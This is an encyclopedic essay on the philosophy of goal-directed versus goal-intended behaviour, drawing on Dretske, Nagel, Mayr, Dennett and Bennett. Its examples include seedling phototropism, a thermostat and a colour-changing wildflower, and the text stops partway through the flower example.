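# Goal-directed and goal-intended behaviour: minimal rationality and where agency begins

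## Having a goal and acting for a reason

Behaviour is goal-directed if it tends towards an end, whether or not anything represents that end. It is goal-intended if it happens because the system producing it represents an end and wants it. The difference is easy to miss because people describe both kinds in the same words. They say that a plant turns in order to get light and that a woman crosses the road in order to get shade, and both statements are true. But the woman crosses because she wants to be in the shade and believes there is some on the other side, while a botanist can explain why the plant turns without crediting it with wants or beliefs.

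The question of where goal-directed behaviour becomes goal-intended belongs to biology and psychology as well as philosophy, and it is close to the question of where agency begins. The American philosopher Fred Dretske worked out a detailed answer. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he tried to keep a place for beliefs and desires in explaining what people do, even though nerves and muscles seem to account for every movement they make. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich 1989) sets out and criticises the book's argument. Dretske calls the least demanding way of doing something for a reason "minimal rationality".

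### What "in order to" leaves open

A teleological explanation accounts for something by the end or goal (*telos* in Greek) that it serves or tends towards. Biologists often explain things this way, as when they say that bees huddle together for the sake of keeping warm. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), observes that phrases like "for the sake of" and "in order to" relate a means to an end, and that a scientist can use them without implying that the system is a purposeful agent.

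Describing a behaviour in this way leaves open whether it tends towards the end, whether anything in the system represents that end, and whether the representation explains why the behaviour happens. For the woman crossing the road, the answer to all three questions is yes. The plant's turning does tend towards light, but it is doubtful that anything in the plant represents getting light as an end, and if nothing does, no such representation can explain the turning.

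Other cases are less clear. A man sitting in the sun wants to cool down, and his sweating cools him. He represents the end and wants it, but he would sweat just as much if he were asleep, so his desire to be cool does not explain the sweating.

Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, gives a subtler example of the same gap. A learner driver decides to stop at a red light. After enough practice, the light alone triggers the braking, and the driver merely expects the car to slow. According to Castelfranchi, this expectation strengthens the habit each time it comes true, but it does not start the action. A goal in the full sense starts an action when the system compares the state it wants with the state of the world, finds a mismatch, and looks for an action that will remove it. Castelfranchi thinks psychologists often go wrong by reading an intention, conscious or unconscious,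 into any human conduct that clearly serves a purpose.

A behaviour can also be goal-intended without tending towards the goal. People may perform a rain dance because they want rain, even though the dance does nothing to bring it. Wesley Salmon uses this example in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, a history of theories of explanation, to illustrate the sociologist Robert Merton's distinction between a custom's manifest function (here, bringing rain) and its latent function (here, holding a society together in hard times). The dance may serve its latent function very well even if none of the dancers has it in mind.

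It is natural to treat goal-intended behaviour as a special case of goal-directed behaviour, and Bennett does so in *Cognitive ethology*, where belief and desire sit within a broader theory of goals. Roughly, an animal has eating as its goal if it reliably does whatever act within its power would soon get it food. It kills when killing would lead to eating, and climbs when climbing would. The dancers do not fit this pattern, because dancing never leads to rain. They fit only if the rule is restated in terms of what they *believe* will bring rain. Since beliefs can be false, an observer who looks only at what the behaviour leads to may pick the wrong goal or find none.

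### Behaviour, representation and agents

Behaviour is narrower than movement. Dretske, as reported by Lockery and Stich, defines behaviour as a process in which some state inside the system causes a movement. If a rat presses a lever, that is the rat's behaviour. If an experimenter pushes the rat's paw down, the paw may travel the same path, but the rat has not done anything. The definition also counts a plant's bending as behaviour when the plant's own growth causes it.

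A representation is a state that stands for things being a certain way, and it can be wrong. Fred walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes there is a beer in the fridge. If somebody has already drunk the beer, Fred's belief is false, but he still walks to the kitchen because of it. His desire also has an object, getting a drink, which may never happen.

"Agent" is harder to pin down, because philosophers use the word in weaker and stronger senses. In the weakest sense, an agent is something that does things, rather than something that things merely happen to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry uses Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider walking across a table. The spider controls the movements of its legs, and those movements have an aim for the spider. If a draught blows it across the table, it is not acting. Human action commonly involves much more.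 People adopt a goal after weighing their options, and they know what they are doing and why without having to work it out. In a stronger sense still, people act on desires they identify with. Anyone who asks where agency begins has to specify which sense they mean, and much of the disagreement about simple organisms arises because people have not done so.

### Two ways of having a reason

The word "reason" is ambiguous in a similar way. A reason in favour of a behaviour is a fact that makes it good to do, whether or not the system is sensitive to that fact. Suppose a loose roof tile is about to fall on the pavement where the woman is walking. The tile is a good reason for her to cross the road, but she does not know about it and crosses for the shade.

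An agent's own reason for a behaviour is a consideration that both counts in favour of the behaviour and explains why the agent did it. The shade meets both conditions, but the tile meets only one. In the same sense, there is a reason in favour of a seedling's bending, since light is good for seedlings, but this does not yet give the seedling a reason of its own. Natural selection may well have favoured bending because light feeds seedlings, but that is a fact about this seedling's ancestors, and it would take an argument to show that it is also this seedling's reason.

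An agent can know of a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The woman might need to go to the bank and know that it is across the road, yet cross only to get out of the sun. For the bank to be her reason, she would have to cross because of it. According to Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, the orthodox view is that this "because" is causal, and that an intentional action is behaviour that the agent's reasons cause in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" excludes flukes. If the woman is so preoccupied with finding shade that she misses the kerb and stumbles across the road, her desire has caused her to cross, but she has not crossed in order to get shade. Dretske also holds a causal view. The chapter *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010) traces his starting point to a thesis that philosophers usually associate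 with Donald Davidson, that reasons make sense of behaviour by being its cause.

Löhrer goes on to reject the orthodox view, as others have. Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, holds that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires depend on a more basic kind, which cites reasons outside the agent's head. On this account, an action comes from a process that adapts its results to whatever it would in fact be rational to do. Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, thinks the two sides are describing different things, since impersonal facts explain some purposive actions and mental states explain others. If that is right, an animal could act purposively without having reasons of its own in the full sense, and it would be a mistake to look for a single test for purposive action.

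### Where the distinction comes from

By the 1940s, biologists were calling the activity of organisms goal-directed. The marine biologist E. S. Russell made it the subject of a chapter in a 1945 book, and an abridged version appeared as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018). In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the philosopher Richard Braithwaite distinguished actions that result from conscious intention from other goal-directed behaviour. According to Salmon, Braithwaite saw nothing puzzling in teleological explanations of intended actions. Salmon's own example is a trip to an Italian grocer to buy fresh pasta. The desire for pasta and the belief that the shop was a good place to get it explain the trip. Both came before the trip and would explain it equally well if the shop had sold out, so the explanation doesn't require a future event to cause a present one.

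For Braithwaite, the difficult cases were goal-directed behaviour that seems to involve no conscious intention, such as rats running mazes and torpedoes homing in on ships. Braithwaite denied that the future result explains such behaviour, though it can seem to when there is no intention to cite. Saying that the torpedo turns in order to hit the ship is shorthand for a longer causal explanation that engineers already know. Nobody could yet give the equivalent explanation for the rat, so the teleological explanation was worth having in that case, but Braithwaite saw no reason to think that a purely physical one was impossible.

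The contrast has gone under several names. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews the work of the biologist Ernst Mayr, who called behaviour "purposive" if the organism has a mental representation of the goal and acts to attain it. He used "teleonomic" for processes that an evolved programme guides to an endpoint, and considered both goal-directed. Castelfranchi reserves the word "goal" for ends that a mind represents and calls the rest functions. "Goal-intended" is less common than these terms but useful, because "goal-directed" can then cover everything that tends towards an end.

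Braithwaite drew the line slightly differently, by asking whether there was a conscious intention. Goal-intended behaviour requires that the system represent an end and want it, either of which could happen without consciousness. A rat that runs to the end of a maze because it wants the food it expects to find there is behaving in a goal-intended way, whether or not it is conscious.

### Three debates with one vocabulary

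Writers in this literature who seem to disagree are often talking about different things. Okasha clears up this confusion by distinguishing three contexts in which people attribute goals to organisms.

Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel were leading figures in the mid-twentieth-century debate about the apparent purposiveness of living things. Their examples included a bacterium moving towards oxygen, a tadpole growing into a frog, and the body keeping the water content of the blood steady. Neither thought that a process needed a mind behind it to have a goal. Okasha doubts that these examples have much in common. Knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog does not help us understand how a salmon finds its way back to the stream where it hatched, and perhaps people group such processes together only because each looks like the work of something aiming at a result. Okasha suggests that the most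 promising candidate for a real common feature is an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps to bring it about. Such a state need not be conscious. One might add that it need not involve wanting anything either, so even if Okasha's suggestion worked for the tadpole, it would not make metamorphosis goal-intended.

The second context is the study of animal minds, where the issue is whether any non-human animals act on mental representations of their goals. Piping plovers, for example, feign a broken wing when a predator comes near their young, and they adjust the display closely to the intruder's position and movement. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau argued that the best explanation is that the plover wants to lead the intruder away. Similar reasoning can mislead in the case of *Portia* spiders, which seem to study the route to their prey before setting off and make detours around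 obstacles, even when a detour takes the prey out of sight. Experiments showed that the spiders follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view and do no planning. Okasha concludes that some animals probably do act on represented goals, but that in other cases the charge of anthropomorphism is fair.

In the third context, evolutionary biologists treat organisms *as if* they were rational agents. They say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. They mean that the behaviour evolved to have this effect, not that the bee reasons this way, since its nervous system is too simple for that. Okasha defends the practice because an organism's traits mostly do work together towards one overall end, its fitness. The practice breaks down when the traits do not work together. An ant carrying a certain liver fluke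 climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climb helps the parasite, which needs to get into a sheep, but it cannot be understood as something the ant would want.

"Goal-directed" changes its meaning between the first of these debates and the second. Mayr and Nagel count an insect flying towards a light as goal-directed. People who study animal minds use it as a standard example of behaviour that is *not* goal-directed, and contrast it with a rat finding its way out of a maze. Braithwaite had grouped a very similar rat with the torpedo. Experimental psychologists use the term more exactly. They call behaviour goal-directed if it depends on what the animal expects its act to bring about and on how much it now wants that result. This sense is much closer to "goal-intended" than to the broad sense of "goal-directed". A paper may therefore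 report as its main finding that a rat's behaviour is goal-directed, a claim that would be a truism in the broad sense.

Once the terms are defined, the remaining question is what an organism or machine needs, beyond behaviour that tends towards an end, to act on a goal of its own. Plants, thermostats, birds, rats, bacteria, chimpanzees, people and learning machines are useful test cases because each isolates one feature that might turn goal-directed behaviour into goal-intended behaviour.

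## A seedling bending towards light

When light reaches a seedling from one side, the stem bends towards the light over the next few hours, a response called phototropism. Biologists now know most of the steps that lead from the light to the bend, so anyone who thinks the seedling has a goal can look for it in those steps.

### How the stem bends

Matton, Oskam and Pierik (2026), in *Plant movements*, describe the process in thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small weed that plant geneticists often study. Light from one side weakens as it crosses the stem, because the tissue scatters and absorbs it. The stem is so thin that biologists long struggled to explain how the light could differ enough between its two sides. According to *Lights, location, action*, a recent paper, air spaces between the cells create the difference by scattering the light.

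Proteins called phototropins, which sit in the cell membranes and respond to blue light, are therefore more active on the lit side. This alters the flow of auxin, a growth hormone, so that it builds up on the shaded side. There it makes the cells pump acid into their walls. The acid helps loosen the walls, and water pressure inside stretches the cells. The shaded side grows longer than the lit side, and the stem bends towards the light.

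Hřivňacký, Rác and colleagues (2026), in *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana*, used ether vapour to delay the bend. Untreated seedlings grown in the dark bent by about 50° after eight hours of weak blue light from one side, and by about 90° after 48 hours. Seedlings in ether vapour hardly bent in the first eight hours, though they still grew a little. Their phototropins reacted to the light as usual, but much less auxin shifted to the shaded side. Once out of the vapour they began to bend, and by 48 hours they had caught up with the untreated seedlings.

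Early explanations were much simpler. According to *Light and gravity signals synergize in modulating plant development*, Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus thought plants bend because the sun dries out the side it shines on. On that view, a seedling bends like a damp plank warping in front of a fire.

In 1880, Charles Darwin and his son Francis published experiments that were evidence against any such direct effect. *The Power of Movement in Plants* describes how they put canary grass seedlings in a dark room, 12 feet from a lamp so dim that they could not see the plants. Within eight hours, all the seedlings had bent slightly towards it. In another trial, the Darwins slipped black-varnished glass tubes over the young shoots and scraped a slit in the varnish, in one case only 0.1 mm wide and 0.4 mm long. The shoots still bent towards the light. The strength of the light also mattered less than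 one would expect. Six pots stood at different distances from a lamp, and the furthest received a hundredth of the light that the nearest did. Yet the seedlings in neighbouring pots bent by such similar amounts that people who tried to rank the pots by bend hesitated or made mistakes. Darwin concluded that light acts on a seedling as a stimulus, somewhat as it acts on an animal's nervous system, and does not bend the tissue directly.

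The Darwins also covered only the tips of the shoots, and *Photoreceptors Regulate Plant Developmental Plasticity through Auxin* summarises the results. When foil or a painted glass tube covered the tip, the lower part of the shoot bent less, whatever light fell on it. If the paint had a tiny slit, the shoot bent towards a weak light on that side, even when a bright light shone on the base from a different direction. The Darwins inferred that "some influence is transmitted" from the tip to the part that bends. Peter Boysen-Jensen, Frits Went and others later showed that this influence is a chemical that moves down the shaded side, and they named it auxin. According to *Strategies of seedlings to overcome their sessile nature*, the light receptor remained unknown for more than a century, until geneticists bred mutants that did not bend and traced the fault to the phototropins.

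Later work has also limited the scope of the Darwins' result. Grass shoots sense light at the tip, but Bastien, Douady and Moulia (2015), in *A Unified Model of Shoot Tropism in Plants*, point out that thale cress has light receptors all along the growing part of the stem.

### Correcting an error

A marble released at the rim of a bowl ends up at the bottom at least as reliably as a seedling ends up pointing at the light. Yet most people who write about goals want to call the seedling's behaviour goal-directed but not the marble's, and they disagree about what the difference is.

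One answer came out of wartime engineering. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. They then proposed a general account of purpose with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). On this account, behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, so that the gap between the system's present state and its goal determines what it does next, and it acts to shrink that gap. A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this condition, but a clock does not, because its movement approaches no final state.

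The seedling meets it too. Bastien and colleagues describe the bending with an equation for the curvature *C* at each point along the stem:

rate of change of *C* = −ν(*A* − *P*) − β*A* − γ*C*

Here *A* is the stem's angle from the vertical at that point and *P* is the angle of the light. The first term is the feedback. The further the stem is from pointing at the light, the faster it curves that way, and the term falls to zero when the two line up. The second term pulls the stem back towards the vertical, because shoots also grow against gravity, and the third straightens any curve. The Greek letters measure how sensitive the stem is to light, gravity and its own curvature. The pulls of light and gravity cancel when *A* equals ν*P*/(ν + β). For a stem equally sensitive to both, with a lamp directly to one side, that angle is halfway between upright and horizontal.

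Rosenblueth and colleagues class the simplest movements towards a stimulus as feedback without prediction. An amoeba follows a moving stimulus, while a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is about to be. The seedling is like the amoeba because it bends towards where the light is now.

The marble is a difficult case because the force on it also depends on its distance from the bottom. Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude it with another of their conditions, that the object must itself supply the energy for what it does. The seedling meets this condition, since growth powers the bend and the lamp only steers it. A more serious difficulty is that feedback needs a signal from the goal. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up, and Okasha argues that feedback alone cannot explain how behaviour can be directed at something that no longer exists.

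### A programme in the genes

Ernst Mayr thought that feedback only makes goal-directed processes more precise, and that the essential part is the evolved programme that guides a process to its endpoint. Mayr used "programme" mainly to mean instructions in the DNA, though learning can modify the programme in some animals. Like the shopper's desire for pasta, the programme exists before the process starts, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. The account also works for the salmon, whose programme is the same whether or not the stream still has water in it.

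On this account, the seedling bends towards the light because its genes contain instructions for doing so, and a tadpole turns into a frog for the same kind of reason. Ernest Nagel objected that the kick of a leg tapped below the kneecap is as much the work of an evolved programme as anything else in the body, yet few people would say that it has a goal. He also argued that Mayr could not consistently exclude automatic processes, such as a stone falling, without also excluding clocks, which Mayr wanted to count as goal-directed. Rosenblueth and colleagues had used the clock as an example of something without a purpose, so even the supposedly clear cases were in dispute.

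Nagel's main objection was that people judge that a seedling is growing towards the light by watching it, without seeing any programme, so the programme cannot be what they are judging. Okasha rightly rejects this argument, because how people recognise a thing is a different question from what makes it that thing. The better objection is that the genome does not work like a list of instructions, since which genes are active depends heavily on conditions inside and outside the cell. For example, Matton and colleagues report that how readily a seedling bends varies with the surrounding shade and the time of day. Calling all this a programme adds little to the description of the mechanism.

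### Many routes to one result

Nagel looked for the difference in how the whole system is organised, and named two marks of a goal-directed process, plasticity and persistence. A process is plastic if it can reach the same result from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the result.

Darwin's tomato seedlings show both marks, as does a tadpole's development. One morning the seedlings bent 90° towards a window. At one o'clock the Darwins turned the pot so that the seedlings pointed away from the light, and by five o'clock they had swung 180° to face it again, though gravity helped with the first half of the turn. The knee reflex shows little of either mark, because the leg kicks in the same way whatever the result.

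So does the marble, which reaches the bottom of the bowl from anywhere on the rim, even if someone nudges it on the way down. To exclude it, Nagel borrowed a further condition, "orthogonality", from Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950). Okasha calls this condition somewhat obscure, but it requires, roughly, that the disturbance and the response be independent except for the way the system happens to connect them. The marble fails because the slope under it fixes the force on it, so nobody could move it up the side of the bowl without changing that force. In the seedling, only a particular arrangement of receptors and transport proteins links the side the light comes from to the side where auxin gathers. The ether experiment broke that link while leaving the light and the receptors as they were.

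Nagel's account sorts the standard examples better than the others so far, but it runs into trouble when a process fails to reach its goal. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. The cat has not reached a goal by any route, and its crouching would look the same if it were hoping for a bird. An obvious repair, which is to say that the cat is after a mouse if it *would* catch one that appeared, fails in two ways. Suppose that, if a mouse appeared, the owner would put down some salmon at that moment and the cat would go for the salmon instead. Then it is false that the cat would catch the mouse, even though it was waiting for one. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it is not waiting for cream. Adding "unless something gets in the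 way" does not help, because the only general definition of an obstacle is something that stops the cat from reaching its goal.

The seedling raises a similar problem even when nothing goes wrong. As it bends, the stem lines up with the light, the difference in brightness between its two sides shrinks, and its leaves get more light. These normally happen together, so watching ordinary seedlings would not show which of them is the goal. The Darwins separated them by painting the tips of shoots. A shoot with a slit in the paint bends towards the weak light at the slit rather than towards the bright light on its base. The difference in light across the tip steers the shoot, even when that takes it away from the brightest light.

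### Goals and functions

A natural reply is that shoots did not evolve with paint on them. The philosopher Larry Wright's analysis of goals gives this reply some support. For Wright, a behaviour is for the sake of a result if it tends to bring about that result and happens *because* it has that tendency. The marble fails the second condition. Rolling downhill takes it to the bottom, but that is not why it rolls.

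It is less clear in what sense the seedling passes. The shoot bends towards whichever side of its tip is lit, whether or not bending that way does it any good. The painted tips count against the reading that a shoot bends left because bending left would bring it into the light, even though the bend changes direction when the lamp moves. The consequences of bending explain the behaviour only through the seedling's ancestors, which did better because bending brought them into the light.

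A history of this kind gives the bending a function, meaning an effect that natural selection favoured. It does not distinguish the seedling's bending from the knee reflex, which presumably spread because it helps animals keep their balance. Appealing to history also makes goal-directedness depend on the past, which some philosophers find odd. If a chance mutation produced the first seedling to bend towards light, that seedling would have bent just as its descendants do, but without a history of selection for bending. Tugby notes that theorists in Nagel's tradition treat goal-directedness as a fact about how a system works now, so they would count the first seedling as goal-directed too.

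Wright also argued that a behaviour's goal and its function can differ. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that they move so as to keep the brightness around them roughly constant, which Wright took to be the goal. Wright thought the function was to maintain their oxygen supply, which varies with sunlight. Okasha agrees that light is the main cue but points out that oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit. The leading hypothesis is that the plankton are avoiding predators. Wright's point still holds, because the plankton respond to brightness but benefit from something else that usually goes with it.

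Canary grass may be a case of the same kind. Its first shoot is a sheath that isn't green and can make little or no food from light, yet it bends towards light very readily. The green leaf that grows out of it hardly bends at all. Darwin suggested that the sheath's bending guides the young plant up through cracks in the soil. If so, the plant benefits from the sheath following light because this leads it out of the ground.

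Wright went further and held that a function can also be something the goal leads to. Okasha is less convinced. Suppose bending lights up the leaves, and lit leaves make sugar. If the sugar helps the plant to survive, then so does the lighting of the leaves, and biologists can choose either as "the" function. In a chain like this, they can always choose the one that matches the goal. The function and the goal are certain to differ only when the benefit merely accompanies what the organism follows.

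Another, simpler difference is that only behaviours and other processes can have goals. A stag's antlers are for something, but as Okasha observes, it makes no sense to ask what their goal is.

### Wanting, powers and fields

Andrew Woodfield took a stricter view in a 1976 book on teleology. He held that the core of the concept of a goal is somebody wanting something. People extend the concept to other processes when an inner state sufficiently like wanting produces them. On this view, the woman who crosses the road for shade literally has a goal, while the seedling has one only by analogy, if at all.

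Nagel replied that if anything in a tadpole represents the frog it will become, it is presumably some complicated part of its genetic material, and he could see no useful sense in which that resembles a desire. The same goes for the seedling. The nearest thing it has to a desire for light is the extra auxin on its shaded side, which does cause the bending. But a desire can lead to different actions depending on what else a person believes, whereas this auxin only makes the cells around it grow.

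Nagel thought the reply showed that Woodfield's account of goals was wrong, since the tadpole clearly has a goal. That is less clear if, as Okasha suspects, such processes only look as if something is aiming at a result. Psychologists have found that people see purposes everywhere from an early age, and scientists may do the same. This is a serious possibility, but the tomato seedlings swung back to the window whether or not anyone saw a purpose in the movement, so the possibility threatens only the idea that everything people call goal-directed shares one underlying property.

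Some recent writers want a more robust property than Nagel's. Tugby suggests that to be goal-directed is to have a certain kind of power, as real as the fragility of a glass. This explains how a cat or a seedling can be directed at an end it never reaches, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. The power counts as goal-directed if it is plastic and persistent, which may be a matter of degree. The account is less useful for finding out which end a system is directed at, because observers still have to work out from its behaviour which power it has.

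Babcock and McShea argue in *Agency as Internal Control* that a goal-directed thing moves within a larger external field that guides it, as sunlight guides a sunflower. Dung beetles use polarised light from the sky to walk away from a dung pile in a straight line, and they lost their way when experimenters fitted them with shields that blocked their view of the sky. The internal mechanism is necessary, but only the field carries the information about which way to go. Babcock and McShea accept that a rock falling down a well is goal-directed to a minimal degree, since gravity guides it to the bottom, and the marble would have to count as well. They reserve agency for things that guide themselves from within.

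Nothing in a seedling settles in advance where the light will be, but the seedling's structure determines which part of the light field affects it. Two shoots in the same light will bend in different directions if the slits in the paint on their tips face different ways.

### An end that nothing represents

In one sense, the seedling's goal is its own. In *Perceiving Plants*, Maher contrasts plants with a water wheel, whose goal is to power a mill. The miller gave the wheel that goal and must correct the wheel if it goes wrong. A plant's shoots grow towards light as part of keeping the plant alive, and the plant itself corrects them if they go off course.

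None of this requires the plant to represent being in the light. The seedling corrects its errors without a record of the correct state to compare with the actual one. The difference in light between the two sides of the stem drives the bending, and that difference shrinks as the stem lines up with the light, so the bending tapers off by itself. The uneven distribution of auxin varies with the direction of the light, so one might say it represents where the light *is*. But the goal is for the plant to be in the light, and no step between the phototropins and the stretching cells represents that.

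Whether other plant behaviour involves more than this, and in particular whether plants can learn, is a separate question. The seedling reaches the light from many starting positions, recovers when someone turns its pot round, and does so by a mechanism that evolved because it gets plants into the light. If all of this can be true of a process in which nothing represents the goal, then these features, even together, do not show that a behaviour is goal-intended.

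## A thermostat and a flower that changes colour

A room thermostat corrects errors much as the seedling does. It turns the furnace on when the room gets too cold and off when the room has warmed up. We know how it came to do this, because an engineer designed it and an electrician connected it. This makes it a convenient way to show what Dretske thinks an explanation of behaviour has to explain.

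### What turns the furnace on

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. When the room falls below, say, 68°F, the strip bends far enough to close a circuit, which turns on the furnace.

We can explain why the thermostat turned on the furnace in two ways. One is that the room got cold. Dretske calls this the triggering cause, the event that makes a behaviour happen now. The other is that an electrician connected the strip to the furnace. This is a structuring cause, which set the system up so that this trigger produces this behaviour. Dretske makes the same distinction with a computer in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

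Lockery and Stich show how different the two explanations can be. In their example, a friend's garage door opens by itself on a warm day. The warmth bent the strip in a wall thermostat, closing a circuit to the door's motor. A visitor who knew every physical detail would still wonder why anyone had connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted the dog to be able to get out in warm weather, or did it as a joke.

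The distinction fits Dretske's definition of behaviour as an inner state (*C*) causing a movement (*M*). The thermostat's behaviour is therefore the bent strip's *causing* the furnace to light, not the lighting itself.

Dretske's defence of reasons depends on this distinction. If Fred's behaviour in walking to the kitchen were just the movement of his legs, nerve signals and muscle contractions would explain all of it, and his belief about the beer would explain nothing further. If his behaviour is *C*'s causing *M*, we can also ask why *C* causes that movement and not another, which a description of the nerve signals does not answer. Dretske proposes that *C* may have come to control *M* because of what *C* indicates about the world. Biological events would then trigger the behaviour, while facts about representation would be among its structuring causes.

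Many critics thought this answered the wrong question. According to the summary in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), Dretske explained why a type of mental state causes one type of movement rather than another, but the critics wanted to know how the content of a belief contributes to each particular movement. For the thermostat, the structuring explanation seems to be enough. The electrician finished the wiring years ago, but it is still in place, and the cold would not have lit the furnace tonight without it. The complaint is more serious in Fred's case, because he may have formed his belief about the beer a minute ago and never acted on it before.

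### Does the thermostat have beliefs?

The thermostat has something like a belief and something like a desire. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* describes Dretske's use of it to illustrate how the two work together. The thermostat's strip registers the room's temperature, but it turns on the furnace only if the room is colder than desired.

The strip is an indicator, an internal state that is reliably correlated with some condition in the world. Indicators are very common, and one indicator can be correlated with many conditions. In Lockery and Stich's example, an unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year. If the tree stood in a dry place, the ring may also indicate that the year was wet. The ring doesn't mean either of these things, because, for Dretske, an indicator represents a condition only if it has the function of indicating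 that condition. This makes error possible, since a strip that has rusted stiff still has the function of indicating the temperature even though it no longer does so.

An engineer connected the strip to the switch because the strip's bend indicates the temperature, so what the strip indicates helps to explain what the thermostat does. This is very close to what Dretske requires of a belief. The difference is that the explanation depends on the engineer, who knew what the strip indicates and wanted to heat rooms. That gave the engineer a reason to build the thermostat that way, but it does not give the thermostat a reason to turn on the furnace.

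Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, was more interested in predicting what a system will do than in how it came to be set up. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. The method works on thermostats. This one "wants" the room to be at 68°F and "believes" that it is colder, so we predict that it will turn on the furnace.

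Dennett claimed that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail. He did not suppose that the strip has tiny thoughts. His claim is harder to dismiss than it sounds. A physicist who could predict the motion of every atom in a city could foretell the exact sounds a woman would make when she phoned for a taxi, and exactly where the taxi would stop. But the physicist might not notice that she would have got a taxi to the same door if she had used different words or another phone, or waved from the kerb. People who know that she wants a taxi can see this at once. They have found a real pattern that is invisible in the motions of the atoms.

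Dennett also asked what would happen if engineers improved the thermostat a little at a time. They might add sensors that detect whether anyone is at home, let it open windows and draw blinds, and then let it order fuel and compare suppliers. Eventually the only practical way to predict its behaviour would be to ask what it was trying to achieve and what it had found out. Dennett saw no point at which the engineers would have to add anything further to turn imitation belief into real belief. If he is right, the plain thermostat differs from a believer only in degree.

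### One mechanism or many

People can take the intentional stance towards anything, which is its weakness. One could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it can do so by keeping still. Dennett would reply that this adds nothing to what everyone already knows about lecterns. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, tried to turn that reply into a test.

The thermostat's switch closes at 66°F and opens at 70°F. This rule covers everything the thermostat does to keep the room near 68°F, and it is simpler than an explanation that involves goals or beliefs. Bennett argues that when a single mechanism covers all the cases, we should prefer the mechanical explanation because its principles apply more widely and allow more precision. The explanation in terms of wants and beliefs is then false, however instructive it may be. It is justified only if it groups together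 cases that no single mechanism covers.

A hungry animal, by contrast, may run, dig, climb, swim or keep still, in response to many kinds of sight, smell and sound. Each episode has its own physical explanation, which may well be deeper than one that mentions food. But it is hard to believe that they all share a physiological feature that is absent when the animal runs or climbs for other purposes. In every episode, though, the animal has evidence that what it is doing will get it food. Someone who knows this can predict that it will go after a rabbit somehow, without knowing which muscles it will use.

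Bennett thinks the test matches how people already use words like "want" and "think". When a chameleon flicks out its tongue and catches a fly, people are inclined to say that it wants the fly and thinks this is how to get it. If biologists then discovered that one simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement accounted for every catch, thoughtful people would take this as evidence that the chameleon had no such thought.

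Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still want to catch them. Bennett answers that this depends on what sets the movement off. If the creature makes the same movement in response to a wide variety of clues that have nothing in common except being evidence of a fly, it passes the test. If one kind of clue produces one kind of movement, Bennett sees no strong intuition that thought is involved. Donald Davidson took the test to imply that an animal could lose its beliefs when scientists discovered how it works. Bennett replies that what matters is whether there is a single mechanism, whether or not anyone knows about it.

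Biologists can also use the test to choose experiments. In an earlier paper, Bennett imagines an animal that makes a particular movement whenever it meets a certain smell. The smell usually means that a leopard is near, and the movement usually takes the animal out of danger. To find out whether avoiding leopards is its goal, an observer should look at cases where the animal has evidence of a leopard without the smell, or where the usual movement would not help. If the animal still does something suitable, either straight away or after a few trials, its behaviour fits a rule about avoiding leopards rather than one about the smell.

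Bennett accepts that the test is a matter of degree. A pattern that draws on thousands of mechanisms passes easily, while one that draws on a handful passes only in part. He and Dennett could therefore agree about much of the series of improved thermostats. But failing the test may not show that a system has no representations. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* argues that representations can matter even in behaviour that does not vary. It proposes testing this by changing the information that a sensory state carries without changing what the state causes.

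Bennett and Dretske disagree more deeply about learning. Dretske thinks it is crucial whether an animal learned a fixed response or was born with it, while Bennett thinks this is quite irrelevant. A rat that has learned to press a lever when a light comes on makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of cue, so it probably fails Bennett's test. Dretske thinks the rat has a reason, because the light came to control the movement through learning. The much-improved thermostat would pass Bennett's test, but it would fail Dretske's if engineers had installed all of its responses.

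### The flower's two pollinators

Dretske's example of a behaviour that evolution set up comes from a wildflower, the scarlet gilia (*Ipomopsis aggregata*), which grows in western North America. According to Awkward Botany's *Year of Pollination*, the plant spends its first year or so as a small rosette of leaves. It then grows a tall stem with dozens of trumpet-shaped flowers and may keep flowering for several months before it dies. Hummingbirds visit the early flowers, which are usually red. Later flowers are often pink or white.

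The botanists Ken Paige and Thomas Whitham spent three years in the early 1980s studying a population of scarlet gilia on Fern Mountain, near Flagstaff, Arizona. In *Individual and population shifts in flower color by scarlet gilia* (1985), they reported that both single plants and whole populations shift from darker to lighter flowers during the season, coinciding with the hummingbirds' departure. The remaining pollinator, a hawkmoth, prefers lighter flowers. Paige and Whitham found that because of this preference, plants that shifted reproduced more successfully than those that did not.

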